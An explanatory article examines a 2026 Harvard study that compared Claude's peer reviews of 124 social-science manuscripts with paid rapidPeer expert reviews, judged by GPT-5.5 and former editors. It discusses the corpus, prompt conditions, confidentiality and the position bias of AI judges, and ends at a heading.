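# How the Harvard rapidPeer study compared AI and human peer reviews

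## Peer review and the question the study asked

In October 2026 two researchers at Harvard University released a working paper comparing peer reviews by an AI system with reviews of the same manuscripts by paid human experts. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that the AI reviews did better on every measure the researchers could construct and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. A second AI system, acting as judge, preferred the AI review in all 132 pairs where it made a consistent choice, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

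### The two jobs of peer review

Peer review is the usual quality check in scholarly publishing. A researcher sends a manuscript to a journal, and the editor asks a few other researchers in the same field to read it and write reports. These reports help the authors improve the work and help the editor decide whether it merits publication (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

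A peer review usually has to help the author improve the paper and help the editor decide whether to publish it, but a reviewer can do one well and the other poorly. A reviewer may offer a dozen sound suggestions for a paper that no journal should publish, which helps the author but is of little use to the editor. Another may see by page three that the data cannot support the conclusion and say so in four lines. The editor then has an answer, but the author has almost nothing to work with. In *Streamlining the Publication Process with the Magaro Peer Pre-Review Program*, Gottesman and Bernhardt quote Stephen Chaudoin of Harvard's Department of Government, who finds journal reviewers understandably more critical because a decision depends on what they write. Chaudoin thinks the same person would probably write a different review for a top journal.

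The human reviews in the study came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review research drafts before they go to a journal. The reviews are double-blind, meaning that author and reviewer do not know each other's names. rapidPeer's guidelines ask reviewers to be comprehensive and help the author revise, rather than focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal or meets a specific standard. Claude, the AI system that wrote the competing reviews, worked from the same guidelines in one of its two conditions. Both sides were therefore reviewing to help the author revise, and the study tests only that kind of reviewing.

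The rapidPeer study's design could not show whether Claude would rank a strong paper above a weak one, because every comparison puts two reviews of the same manuscript side by side. An editor has to compare manuscripts with each other or with the journal's own standard. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review* (2026) examines whether AI can help tell which papers are better, using evidence from finance and accounting. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes the work of the computer scientist James Zou, who finds AI very good at spotting gaps but holds that judgment calls still need humans. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) similarly argues that an editor who picks among sound papers is deciding what deserves researchers' attention, and that this decision belongs with a person who is accountable for it.

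The two jobs overlap, because editors also read the list of weaknesses in a review. It is reasonable to guess that a more accurate list leads to better decisions, but King and Worthington did not test this. They also did not measure how much authors' revisions improved the papers, so even on the first job their evidence covers only the quality of the reviews themselves.

### Why anyone would run the comparison

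King and Worthington begin with a long list of long-standing complaints about human peer review. Reviewers of the same manuscript often disagree, they miss major errors, they take a long time, and editors have trouble recruiting them. Reviewers are also using AI, with or without journals' approval. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review* cites figures for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, where a detection tool classified roughly one review in five as entirely AI-written and found signs of AI use in over half. Journals' rules differ even within finance. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft their reports with AI, provided they check the facts and remain accountable. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, forbids reviewers to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool.

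Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, had called for an experiment of roughly this kind. According to Turner, Bloom wanted AI compared with the alternative editors really have, the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. King and Worthington set a harder test by comparing AI with well-paid experts who had read the whole paper and wanted to be asked back. The reasoning is that if AI can beat these experts, it should easily beat ordinary referees.

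Concluding that AI reviews beat typical human reviews because they beat the best ones assumes that the rapidPeer reviews are better than ordinary journal reviews and that both serve the same purpose. The second assumption is only partly true, because a journal referee also writes for the editor. The inference is therefore good for advice to authors but weak for verdicts on papers.

### Language models as writers and as judges

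A large language model is an AI system trained on vast collections of text to analyze and generate written language. A user gives it an instruction, called a prompt, along with any material it needs, and the model produces a reply. In this study, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, received manuscripts and wrote reviews of them.

The AI judge was another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A language model needs no special machinery to act as a judge. The researcher gives it two reviews and a prompt asking which is better, and its answer counts as the verdict. The advantage is that a model can make many comparisons. The study has 134 pairs, each with one human and one AI review of the same manuscript. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews in each pair overall and in up to seven separate areas, making each comparison in both orders. This produced up to 2,144 verdicts before any scoring, compared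 with 30 from the three human editors combined.

Verdicts from a language model are useful only if they track quality, and these models have known weaknesses as judges. One is that a model may favor whichever text comes first or last. Repeating the comparison with the order reversed deals with this quite well. King and Worthington credited a review with a win, making the pair a "decided pair," only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders. A judge that always picked the first review would therefore produce no decided pairs.

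The judge's taste is harder to correct for. A model might favor text from its own family, so King and Worthington took the writer and the judge from different companies. The worry remains because, as they acknowledge, earlier research has found that AI models can prefer text by other AI models. They also cite evidence that overall quality scores can be too high for AI reviews that are fluent but generic or poorly grounded in the manuscript. Reversing the order of the reviews solves neither problem, since a judge that favors polished prose will favor it in both positions. King and Worthington therefore had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and brought in human editors for a sample of the pairs. These additional tests are much of what makes the study persuasive.

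GPT-5.5 judged the reviews in two ways, by choosing between them and by scoring each one from 0 to 10. A choice shows which review it preferred, but not by how much. Suppose an AI review scored 7.1 and the human review 7.0 on each of ten manuscripts. The AI would win all ten choices with an average lead of only 0.1 points. If it instead led by four points on six manuscripts and trailed by half a point on the other four, it would win only 60% of the choices but lead by 2.2 points on average. Scores show the size of the difference, but nobody has defined what a 6 means, so a judge may bunch its scores together or spread them out. Using both measures makes up for some of the weaknesses of each, but it doesn't help if the judge is assessing the wrong thing.

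In an early critique, *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) argues that a win rate near 100% should arouse suspicion, noting that researchers are typically happy with an r² of about 0.3 (the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for). The comparison is loose, because a win rate and an r² measure different things, and a small, consistent lead is enough to produce a win rate near 100%. The suspicion still has some merit, because a judge with a consistent preference for some feature that all the AI reviews share, such as length or polish, would produce the same result. The win rate alone cannot show whether the AI reviews were better or the judge favored such a feature.

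### The authors and their stake in rapidPeer

Gary King is a University Professor at Harvard and directs its Institute for Quantitative Social Science (IQSS), which developed rapidPeer. Steven Worthington is the institute's director of data science. Both men helped create and run rapidPeer.

Worthington's involvement is publicly documented. In an article by Gottesman and Bernhardt, Worthington speaks for the Peer Pre-Review Program, which IQSS launched in early 2019, and calls it "the ideal journal model from a researcher perspective." The program appears to be rapidPeer under an earlier name, since IQSS's *rapidPeer* page credits the same donors and includes praise from the same users in nearly the same words.

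King and Worthington disclosed their role as a conflict of interest, EconoTimes reports, and added that the findings did not favor the service. That is a fair point, since reporting that a language model outdoes a service's reviewers does not advertise the service. But the conflict also affects the title's claim that the human reviews were "at their best." King and Worthington write that they know of no collection of human reviews produced under better conditions. In saying so they are vouching for their own service, and they also make the AI's result more impressive. The claim does not rest entirely on their word, because they also surveyed the authors who had received the reviews and consulted former journal editors.

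### Two versions and an early reception

The paper's first version is dated 22 October 2026, and King and Worthington posted it on King's website the same day. They posted a revision on 28 October with the same abstract but a different structure. The first version covered the research design, then the results, including tests of rival explanations, and then journal policy. The revision gives those robustness checks (tests of whether a result survives a change in how the researchers got it) a longer section of their own, with at least eleven numbered parts, and opens the final discussion with the remaining threats to the findings.

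Some of this was already in the first version. 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report of 25 October, counted ten kinds of robustness check there. Turner wrote on 24 October and Erz on 27 October, so both were responding to the first version. EconoTimes covered the revision on 29 October, and Dolan's longer account appeared on 12 November.

By then, according to Erz, the first responses had already split three ways. Some people welcomed relief from unpaid drudgery, some believed on principle that reviewing must stay human, and some searched the appendix for faults. Erz sides with the last two groups, but credits King and Worthington with obtaining an ethics review, taking steps to keep the manuscripts out of the AI companies' training data, and running many checks. Erz also uses language models to review drafts before any colleague sees them, and believes they are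 excellent at it.

Erz, though, takes the paper to argue that language models could do all the peer reviewing. That would include advising editors on what to publish, which the study did not test. The title may invite this reading. Turner, who is friendlier to the result, also dislikes the word "dominate." Turner had earlier co-written a paper that assigned quality control to AI and left judgments of novelty and feasibility to humans. Turner now thinks this division may have been "a little too conservative" for the part of reviewing that helps authors improve a paper, but does not say the same about deciding what to publish.

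### What the authors expected, and what they tested

Based on research on earlier models, King and Worthington expected AI to beat human reviewers in some areas, some of the time, but not in every area. They reported this expectation alongside their result, so it is weak evidence, but it was in line with the literature. Previous researchers had recommended AI only as a supplement to human reviewers, and two comparisons from 2026 had pointed in opposite directions.

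The study consists of several tests on the same set of reviews. GPT-5.5 chose between the two whole reviews in each pair, ranked them again in seven areas such as methods and sources, and rated each review. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing where the reviews came from. A claim audit checked the reviews' claims about a manuscript against the manuscript itself, and a separate check looked for invented citations. The remaining tests examined other explanations for the AI's lead, including the length and style of its reviews and the possibility that Claude's training data included work published after the authors submitted their drafts.

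## The manuscripts and the paid human reviews

### From submission to review

To get a rapidPeer review, a researcher must belong to Harvard, Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) or Notre Dame. According to rapidPeer's *Submissions* page, the service is open to social scientists, broadly defined to include historians and lawyers, if their research treats human beings "as whole organisms." A study of metabolism is therefore ineligible. King and Worthington describe rapidPeer as a service for university faculty, but its current rules also admit postdoctoral researchers, recent PhDs and graduate students working on a job market paper, the paper they show to prospective employers. Some of the manuscripts in the study may therefore be by beginners.

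The author uploads a PDF without names and supplies the names and institutions separately. The author must name eight to ten potential reviewers from other institutions and can list people who should not review the paper. The author can also say what type of journal the paper is aimed at and which sections need the most attention.

The list of potential reviewers does not quite fit the paper's description of the service. King and Worthington write that experts in the field carefully choose the reviewers, and they do not mention nominations by authors. Presumably an editor at rapidPeer picks from the author's list or uses it as a starting point. Authors know who works on their subject, so their nominations probably make the reviews better informed, but they may also nominate people they expect to be kind. An author who has supplied ten names can also make a fair guess at who wrote the review,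 which weakens the double-blinding somewhat. Kosuke Imai, a Harvard professor whom IQSS quotes on its page for the service, values the mutual anonymity because it lets reviewers feel comfortable criticizing the work.

rapidPeer pays the reviewer for each review. King and Worthington say only that it pays "well," but almost any fee would be unusual. The Unjournal's *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* cites a report by Charness and colleagues, who found that few economics journals paid reviewers and that two of the leading ones paid $100. The same page cites a survey in which the median economist spent nine working days a year on refereeing, most of it unpaid. rapidPeer also tells reviewers that if they do a good job they will probably get another chance to review for pay, or to submit a paper of their own. The evidence that The Unjournal cites for paying reviewers concerns speed, however. It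 suggests that payment gets reviews in sooner, which is a different thing from making them better.

The reviewer receives the anonymized manuscript and can consult any supplementary files. 新智元 counts 13 items in the guidelines, which ask the reviewer to read the entire paper, make constructive suggestions throughout and write at least 1.5 to 2 pages. King and Worthington contrast this with habits they have seen in journal reviewers, such as hunting for a fatal flaw on page three so they can stop reading, or focusing too much on their own work. Reviewers may also suggest where to publish the paper.

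Authors receive a free review in about 30 days. According to Notre Dame's page on the IQSS program, the reviewers come from more than 60 institutions worldwide.

### The corpus

King and Worthington used all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted to rapidPeer between 2019 and 2026. Ten had two independent human reviews and the other 114 had one, for a total of 134 reviews. Including them all was a good decision because it prevented the selection of manuscripts on which the human reviewer had done badly.

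The corpus is small for the time it covers, at about 16 manuscripts a year, and the service changed during that time. Salazar (2023) reports in *IQSS Welcomes WashU into Magaro Peer Pre-Review Consortium* that WashU was the first outside partner and would add its own associate editors and reviewers. The human reviews therefore come from a service that Harvard ran alone until April 2023, and from a wider network after that.

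rapidPeer also accepts grant proposals, book proposals, single sections of papers and preregistration plans, in which researchers set out a study before carrying it out. King and Worthington describe their 124 items as "scholarly paper submissions," so these other documents were probably left out. The papers themselves may have been at quite different stages, since the service takes complete drafts as well as polished papers. A draft usually has more wrong with it than a paper that is ready for a journal. This may favor a reviewer who can produce a long list of problems, though nobody has shown that it did so here.

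Most manuscripts had only one human review, whereas a journal editor usually has two or three, which often raise different points. Only ten manuscripts had two human reviews, too few to estimate reliably how much a second expert would have added. For those ten, the same AI review appears in two pairs, so the study's 134 pairs are not fully independent, but so few repeats can hardly affect the result.

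### The dispute over the mix of fields

King and Worthington say that the manuscripts come from a wide range of research, including statistical analyses, formal mathematical modeling and "purely qualitative studies," which use material such as interviews, observation or historical documents rather than measurements. But Erz reports that critics who had gone through the paper's appendix, including Per Engzell and Lauren Donohue, described the manuscripts as almost exclusively quantitative or empirical, with little qualitative work.

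Both descriptions can be true. If, for example, three of the 124 manuscripts were interview studies, the corpus would include purely qualitative work and still be almost entirely quantitative. Neither King and Worthington's sentence nor Erz's summary gives numbers for each kind of research, so the exact share of qualitative work is unclear. The critics' wording is also imprecise, because interview studies are empirical too.

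The corpus is probably heavily quantitative, judging by what is known about the service. rapidPeer welcomes research with "either a quantitative or qualitative focus," according to its *About the Journal* page. But it belongs to IQSS, an institute for quantitative social science, whose *Roadmap* for the service describes the intended users as people from "disciplines focused on empirical research." IQSS also showcases three papers that went through the service, on the political climate and anti-Black content in the media of the 1890s, the news ecosystems of high- and low-credibility publishers, and how the brain's visual cortex represents nearby views. None looks purely qualitative, though three papers chosen for a web page are weak evidence about the other 121 or more.

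The mix of manuscripts matters because different kinds of research require different reviewing skills. A reviewer of a statistical paper can find much of what they need in the paper itself to check whether the model suits the data and whether the tables support the text. A reviewer of an ethnography, a study based on long observation of a group of people, may need to know the place or the community to see what the author has missed. An AI system could be excellent at reviewing statistical papers and mediocre at reviewing ethnographies.

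If the corpus contains only a handful of qualitative papers, even a perfect record on them would show very little. For example, if there were five, each with one human review, an AI that was only slightly better than the human reviewers, winning 55% of the time, would still win all five comparisons about one time in 20. The overall result is therefore good evidence about quantitative social science but much weaker evidence about history or anthropology, although rapidPeer accepts papers in both fields. The eligibility rules exclude most of the natural sciences.

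### What "at their best" rests on

The phrase "at their best" in the paper's title is based partly on these working conditions and partly on the opinions of people who read the reviews: King and Worthington, their staff, the authors who received the reviews, and some former journal editors.

rapidPeer surveyed authors a week after they received their reviews, and 74 answered. Of these, 65 (88%) rated the quality of their review high or very high, EconoTimes reports. Asked how willing they would be to recommend rapidPeer to other faculty, on a scale that went up to 10, the median author answered 10. King and Worthington put the detailed survey results in the appendix of their first version and moved them into the paper itself when they revised it.

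These ratings are very good, but many authors are missing from them. If rapidPeer sent one questionnaire for each manuscript, 50 of the 124 went unanswered. The share of satisfied authors would be 52% if all 50 of the missing authors were disappointed and 93% if they were all pleased. The true share is probably closer to 93%, since busy people ignore surveys for many reasons, but authors who were unimpressed by a free service may well have been less likely to respond.

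The authors also had no AI review to compare with the human one. They must have judged it against the reviews they were used to, mostly from journals, and a friendly two-page report from someone who had read the whole paper would do well by that standard. Their answers therefore support the claim that rapidPeer reviews are better than ordinary ones, but don't show how they would have rated Claude's review of the same paper. An author who gave the human review top marks might still have preferred Claude's.

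The survey is also limited by its timing, because after a week few authors would have finished revising and hardly any would have heard from a journal. They could say whether the advice seemed sensible, but not whether it worked. One user, Yuhua Wang of Harvard, did express certainty in a testimonial on the IQSS page that a journal would have rejected the paper out of hand without rapidPeer. But IQSS chose that testimonial to promote the service, and nobody knows what the journal would have done. Whether authors would recommend rapidPeer also depends partly on its speed and price, since they might recommend a fast, free service even after a merely decent report.

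According to King and Worthington, all the former editors they consulted said that the rapidPeer reviews were among the best they had seen as editors. These editors had read a great many reviews, but the consultation was informal. King and Worthington do not say how many editors they asked, how many reviews each one read, or who picked the reviews. People also tend to be generous when a colleague asks for an opinion of the colleague's own project. The editors' praise is still some evidence that the reviews were good, but it should carry less weight than the survey.

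Even if every author and editor was right, "at their best" would describe the reviewing conditions better than the reviewers. Paying experts well and asking for a full reading should bring out their best work, but it does not make them the best reviewers in the field. Identifying the best reviewers requires some measure of how well each one performed.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists scored the correctness, significance and supporting evidence of 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. King and Worthington had no comparable expert scores to identify the best reviewers in advance, though they ran a separate test limited to the human reviews that the AI judge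 had rated highest.

Turner thinks the design in a way favored the human reviewers, and it did, compared with ordinary refereeing. The title can fairly be read to mean that the study used human reviews written under unusually good conditions and well liked by most of the authors who answered a survey. The study leaves open how the AI would compare with the best reviewer in each field.

### Whether people wrote the human reviews

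Comparing human and AI reviews makes sense only if people wrote the human ones. King and Worthington believe they did, "near as we can tell," because many of the reviews are older than ChatGPT, their quality and style did not change over time, and the reviewers were paid for their work and responsible for it.

The first reason is close to conclusive for the early years, because very few social scientists had a tool that could write a passable review before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For reviews written after that, the case depends on the other two reasons.

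The steady style is the better evidence of the two. If reviewers had begun using ChatGPT to write whole reports in 2023, the later reviews would probably read differently from the earlier ones. But if only five of 60 reviewers had used AI heavily, the average style might barely have changed, and a reviewer who drafted with AI and then rewrote the text would be even harder to notice.

Reviewers who hope for more paid work have a reason to be careful, but being paid per review also gives them a reason to finish quickly. Some reviewers use AI even when told not to. The machine-learning conference ICML randomly assigned reviewers in 2026 to different rules on AI, and 新智元 reports that 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers in the group barred from using it admitted doing so. At the journal *Organization Science*, an analysis with the AI detector Pangram found some AI-generated text in nearly 40% of recent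 reviews, according to Scalene, a newsletter on peer review. The fastest-growing group was reviews that the detector scored as 30% to 70% AI-written. Those reviewers worked under different conditions from rapidPeer's, but the figures make it hard to believe that every rapidPeer review from 2025 and 2026 was free of AI. Running a detector over the later reviews would be a more direct check than looking for a change in style, but King and Worthington do not mention such a check among their reasons.

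Hidden use of AI by some of the human reviewers would do little to weaken the main finding. Help from a recent model would probably have made their reviews more like Claude's and narrowed the gap. Help from a weak early model could have made a review worse and so made Claude look better by comparison. But this cannot account for the overall result, because there was no pair in which GPT-5.5 consistently preferred the human review, including the pairs in which the human review was written before ChatGPT existed.

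## How Claude's reviews were produced

King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review each of the 124 manuscripts twice, for a total of 248 AI reviews. In the matched condition, Claude had nearly the same material as the human reviewers. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for an AI reviewer and could search the web.

### The common setup

Both conditions used Claude's maximum reasoning setting. This setting controls how much Claude reasons in writing before it answers. While reasoning, it might compare a table with the text or drop a criticism that turns out to be wrong. More reasoning takes longer and costs more, so the study shows what Claude could do when speed and price hardly mattered. A referee who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot on its ordinary settings may get a worse review.

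Claude wrote each review in an isolated call, a separate request with no memory of the others, so it could not pick up habits from earlier manuscripts or improve its second review of a paper by rereading its first. King and Worthington generated only one review per manuscript in each condition, so they could not choose the best of several. However, a language model's answers to the same request vary somewhat, and a single review doesn't show by how much. This variation should roughly average out over 124 manuscripts, but an author with one paper might get one of Claude's weaker reviews.

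### The matched condition

In the matched condition, Claude received the anonymized manuscript, with its figures and tables, and rapidPeer's reviewer guidelines word for word. It had no external tools, so it could not look anything up.

Claude worked from the same manuscript and guidelines as the human reviewers, so any difference in quality probably comes from the reviewers themselves rather than from better instructions. The guidelines were written for people, and nobody had adapted them to get the best results from a language model, which, if anything, should have put Claude at a disadvantage.

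Authors can set up a very similar review themselves. Turner advises them to give a current AI model their manuscript and the journal's reviewer guidelines before they submit, then draft the reply they would send if a human had raised the same points. Bloom, the editor who had called for an experiment like this one, tried an AI review on a paper he had already submitted to a leading cognitive science journal. According to Turner, Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wrote that he wished he had run the review before submitting.

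### The tuned condition

For the tuned condition, King and Worthington wrote what they call an agent prompt. An agent here is a model that works through a task in several steps and chooses each next step itself, such as what to search for. Claude ran web searches for every tuned review, averaging 12.4 per review and about 1,500 in total.

The prompt, which 新智元 compares to instructions from a strict supervisor, told Claude to read the full text, figures and tables thoroughly and look for earlier research that the paper had missed. Claude could cite only works it had found in a search, not from memory, and had to supply a link for each. This rule addresses a well-known failing of language models, which sometimes invent references that look real. King and Worthington later found no invented references in the tuned reviews. Claude also had to identify which problems threatened the whole paper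 and put the two or three most important ones first, without pleasantries or padding.

Most of this advice would also help a human reviewer, which makes the tuned results harder to interpret. The human experts had only rapidPeer's guidelines, and some might have written better reviews if someone had told them to begin with the two or three most important problems. So when a tuned review beats a human one, the reason could be the model, the prompt or the web search.

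Comparing the tuned reviews with the matched ones only partly solves this problem, because they differ in both the prompt and the use of web search. To separate the two effects, King and Worthington would have needed two more sets of reviews, one with the ordinary guidelines and web search, and one with the tuned prompt and no search. But search probably explains the improvement in the review area of sources, where Claude's lead grew from modest without search to complete with it.

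An editor or a university may only want to know whether the best AI reviewer its operators can set up gives authors better advice than a paid expert. The tuned condition tests this more directly than the matched condition, which is more suitable for testing whether Claude reviews better than the experts when both have the same brief.

Accounts of the study sometimes fail to distinguish the matched reviews from the tuned ones. Turner, for example, says Claude worked from the same instructions as the human reviewers, which is true only of the matched condition. Judging by the figures in 新智元's report, the main results for the seven review areas come from the tuned reviews, while the claim audit used the matched ones. Claude therefore had web access when it wrote the reviews that scored nearly perfectly on sources, but not when it wrote those with the low error rate.

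### Safeguards against tuning to the test

Someone who writes a special prompt for one side of a comparison could tailor it to the judge. If King and Worthington had tried 20 prompts and kept the one whose reviews GPT-5.5 scored highest, some of that prompt's success would have come from matching what GPT-5.5 tends to score highly, and the scores would have overstated the reviews' quality.

As precautions, King and Worthington wrote the prompt before any judging, never adjusted it in response to the judges' scores, and left out the judging rubric (the criteria on which the AI judge compared the reviews). The prompt is in the paper's appendix, so readers can check that it omits the rubric, but they cannot tell from its text when it was written or whether it was adjusted in response to the scores.

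These precautions rule out the worst kind of tuning, but not a milder kind. King and Worthington could have tried a draft of the prompt on a few manuscripts, read the reviews and revised the prompt without seeing any scores. They don't report doing this, and it would be normal practice, but it would have given Claude's instructions a round of improvement that the human reviewers' instructions did not get for this contest.

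The prompt and the rubric could also overlap even if neither was copied from the other, since the same researchers were responsible for both. Claude's instructions told it to look for missed research, and GPT-5.5 compared the reviews on sources, among other areas. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because almost anyone would expect a good review to point out missing literature. Leaving the rubric out of the prompt is therefore a weaker safeguard than it may appear. The matched condition is less open to this objection, because its human reviewers had the same guidelines as Claude.

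### What still differed between Claude and the experts

King and Worthington acknowledge that two differences remained even in the matched condition. First, human reviewers could consult a manuscript's supplementary files, but Claude could not. Social scientists often use these files for questionnaires, proofs and extra statistical tests, so a reviewer without them might ask for a test that the author had already run. This difference favored the human reviewers, though nobody knows how many of them opened the files.

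The second difference favored Claude, whose training data may include work published after the author submitted the manuscript. If a researcher sent a draft to rapidPeer in 2019 and published the article in 2021, Claude might have learned from the finished article or from later papers that criticized it, none of which the 2019 reviewer could have read. King and Worthington tested for this by comparing Claude's ratings of older and newer manuscripts, and found almost no difference.

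The conditions for Claude and the human reviewers may have differed in other ways that King and Worthington do not list. A human expert could presumably look up a half-remembered article, so taking away Claude's web access in the matched condition probably put it at a disadvantage. King and Worthington's list of what Claude received also does not include authors' notes about their intended journal and the sections that needed attention. If rapidPeer passed these notes on to the human reviewers, those reviewers knew something about the author's needs that Claude didn't.

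Web search creates a more serious problem in the tuned condition. Claude was searching the web in 2026 while reviewing manuscripts that went back to 2019. It could have found the published version of the paper it was reviewing, including improvements that journal referees had asked for. It could also have recommended literature that did not exist when the author wrote the draft, and a judge that did not check dates might count such advice as a strength. King and Worthington's description of the tuned condition does not mention a cutoff date for the searches.

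The training-data test does not cover this because, according to 新智元, it used the reviews that Claude wrote without web access. It would help to compare the tuned reviews by submission year in a similar way, and to count how often Claude's searches turned up a later version of the manuscript. The problem affects the size of Claude's lead in the tuned condition more than whether Claude led, since Claude also got much higher ratings than the human reviewers without web access.

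Searching could also undo some of the anonymity. Social scientists often post drafts online or present them at conferences, so a search for a paper's topic might bring up the authors' names. King and Worthington mention the worry that AI reviewers may favor authors from prestigious institutions. Removing the names is a sensible protection against this, but it works less well when the reviewer, whether AI or human, can search.

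### Confidential manuscripts and the ethics review

An unpublished manuscript belongs to its author, who may have good reasons to keep it private. Another researcher could use the idea first, or an early error could circulate under the author's name. Sending the manuscript to an AI company adds the risk that the company will use it to train later models, which might reproduce parts of it.

According to *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026), Elsevier bans reviewers from uploading manuscripts to AI tools but lets them use AI to improve the language, clarity and structure of reports they have written themselves. A reviewer for an Elsevier journal therefore could not follow King and Worthington's procedure in either condition. An author who uploads their own draft, as Turner suggests, does not breach anyone else's confidentiality.

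King and Worthington had to send the manuscripts to two companies, because Anthropic's model reviewed them and some parts of the judging required giving them to OpenAI's model. Erz credits King and Worthington with taking steps to keep the manuscripts out of training data. Those steps probably included using an enterprise account, a type sold to organizations, and Turner notes that they disclosed using one. Contracts for these accounts commonly bar the provider from training on the customer's material. This protection depends on the provider honoring the contract, but many universities accept the same arrangement for their email.

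Another, smaller risk in the tuned condition was that Claude's searches for related work could reveal an unpublished idea, because Claude had to put part of a manuscript's subject into its queries and a precise query can reveal the idea. Whether this exposed anything depends on which search service Claude used and what data the service kept. The matched condition did not carry this risk because Claude made no searches.

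Erz notes that King and Worthington requested an ethics review from an institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on people at an American university, and discussed possible legal problems. Erz does not report what the board decided. Such boards can approve research on existing records without everyone's consent, so the request alone does not show whether the manuscripts' authors or the human reviewers agreed to this use of their work. It seems fair for them to ask about this, since the authors had sent their drafts to a service that promised expert feedback, and the reviewers had written for one author, not for a comparison with AI.

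### Newer models

Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's latest model when King and Worthington's paper appeared, although they write that "the latest AI" wins in every area. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes that model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 5, so Opus 4.8 was at least two releases behind a month before the paper came out. This is common in AI research because running and writing up a study takes longer than the gap between model releases.

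The model's age does not weaken the finding that an AI system wrote better-rated reviews than these experts. It suggests that the best AI reviewer available now is better than the one in the study. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is better at mathematical and scientific reasoning and at long professional tasks, which should help a reviewer.

Opus 5.5 may write better reviews, but that is still a guess because its reported gains are in other kinds of work. A newer model might be harsher or wordier, or might follow the same prompt differently. Turner asked Opus 5.5 to review King and Worthington's paper as if they had submitted it to PNAS, a leading general science journal, and posted the review and the prompt. This shows how easily anyone can get such a review, but it is weak evidence about whether the newer model is better, because there is no human review to compare it with.

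Rerunning the study with a newer model would be worthwhile, but the results might be less informative than they sound. Opus 4.8 already won every decided pair, so a better model could hardly improve on that record and would have to show progress in the ratings or the error rate. The 124 manuscripts also become less suitable as a test over time, because more of them will have been published and each new model will probably have trained on more recent text. That makes it harder to tell whether a model found a paper's weaknesses or had already read about them. A fairer test would use manuscripts submitted after the new model's training data ended, along with new human reviews of those manuscripts.

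## GPT-5.5's choice between whole reviews

In the study's headline test, GPT-5.5 read 134 pairs of reviews and chose the better one in each pair. Both reviews in a pair were of the same manuscript, one by a paid expert and one by Claude. Claude's were probably its tuned reviews, since the results by review area that King and Worthington report alongside this test seem to come from those.

### The procedure

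King and Worthington first removed the formatting from both reviews, along with anything that identified their source, 新智元 reports. GPT-5.5 then read the two reviews one after the other and picked one. It repeated the comparison in the opposite order, and the pair counted as decided only if it picked the same review both times.

Stripping the formatting was sensible because language models tend to use headings, bold type and bullet points, while many referees write plain paragraphs. With the formatting intact, GPT-5.5 could often have distinguished the AI review from the human one by layout alone. It may have been able to distinguish them anyway, since wording and length are also clues to who wrote a review.

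The judge came from OpenAI and the reviewer from Anthropic so that the two would "share no lineage," in King and Worthington's words. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, reports that researchers have found language models unfairly favor their own text. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) adds that this favoritism may extend to closely related models. If one Claude model had judged another's reviews and preferred them every time, the result would have been hard to trust.

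Using another company's model removes the most obvious form of this bias, but perhaps not all of it. *Fairness or Fluency?* also cites evidence that judges may favor any text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Claude's prose could well be more predictable to GPT-5.5 than a sociologist's. The separate test with restyled human reviews is relevant to this possibility.

### What the order-reversal rule does

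AI judges can strongly favor a text because it comes first or last. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured this bias in three models using SummEval, a standard collection of news article summaries. In 908 comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, did not consistently choose the same summary when the order was swapped. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of these comparisons and the first both times in only one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also favored the second summary, by 273 to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, was more even, at 68 to 38.

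None of these models is GPT-5.5, and their figures don't carry over to it. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting for position bias, notes that order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. But the figures are a reason not to trust a single verdict in a single order. Judging twice with the order swapped is a common remedy, which *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* credits to Zheng and colleagues in 2023.

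Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first review, or always the second, decides no pairs. A judge that flips a coin each time has a one-in-four chance of picking the AI review twice and the same chance of picking the human review twice, so on average it leaves half the pairs undecided. Over 134 pairs, it would give each side an average of 33.5 wins and leave 67 pairs undecided.

Suppose a judge picks the AI review with probability *p* in either order, and its two choices are independent. The AI review then wins *p*² of the pairs, the human review wins (1 − *p*)², and 2*p*(1 − *p*) are undecided. If *p* is 0.9, those shares are 81%, 1% and 18%.

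This example shows that the rule can mislead, because leaving out the undecided pairs makes a fairly strong preference look almost unanimous. The judge picked the human review one time in ten, yet the AI review won 81 of the 82 decided pairs, or nearly 99%. A win rate among decided pairs therefore means little without the number of undecided pairs.

| Judge | AI review wins | Human review wins | Undecided | AI share of decided pairs |
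|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first review | 0% | 0% | 100% | None decided |
| Flips a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the AI review 90% of the time | 81% | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.5 in the rapidPeer study | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 100% |

### The result and its two counts

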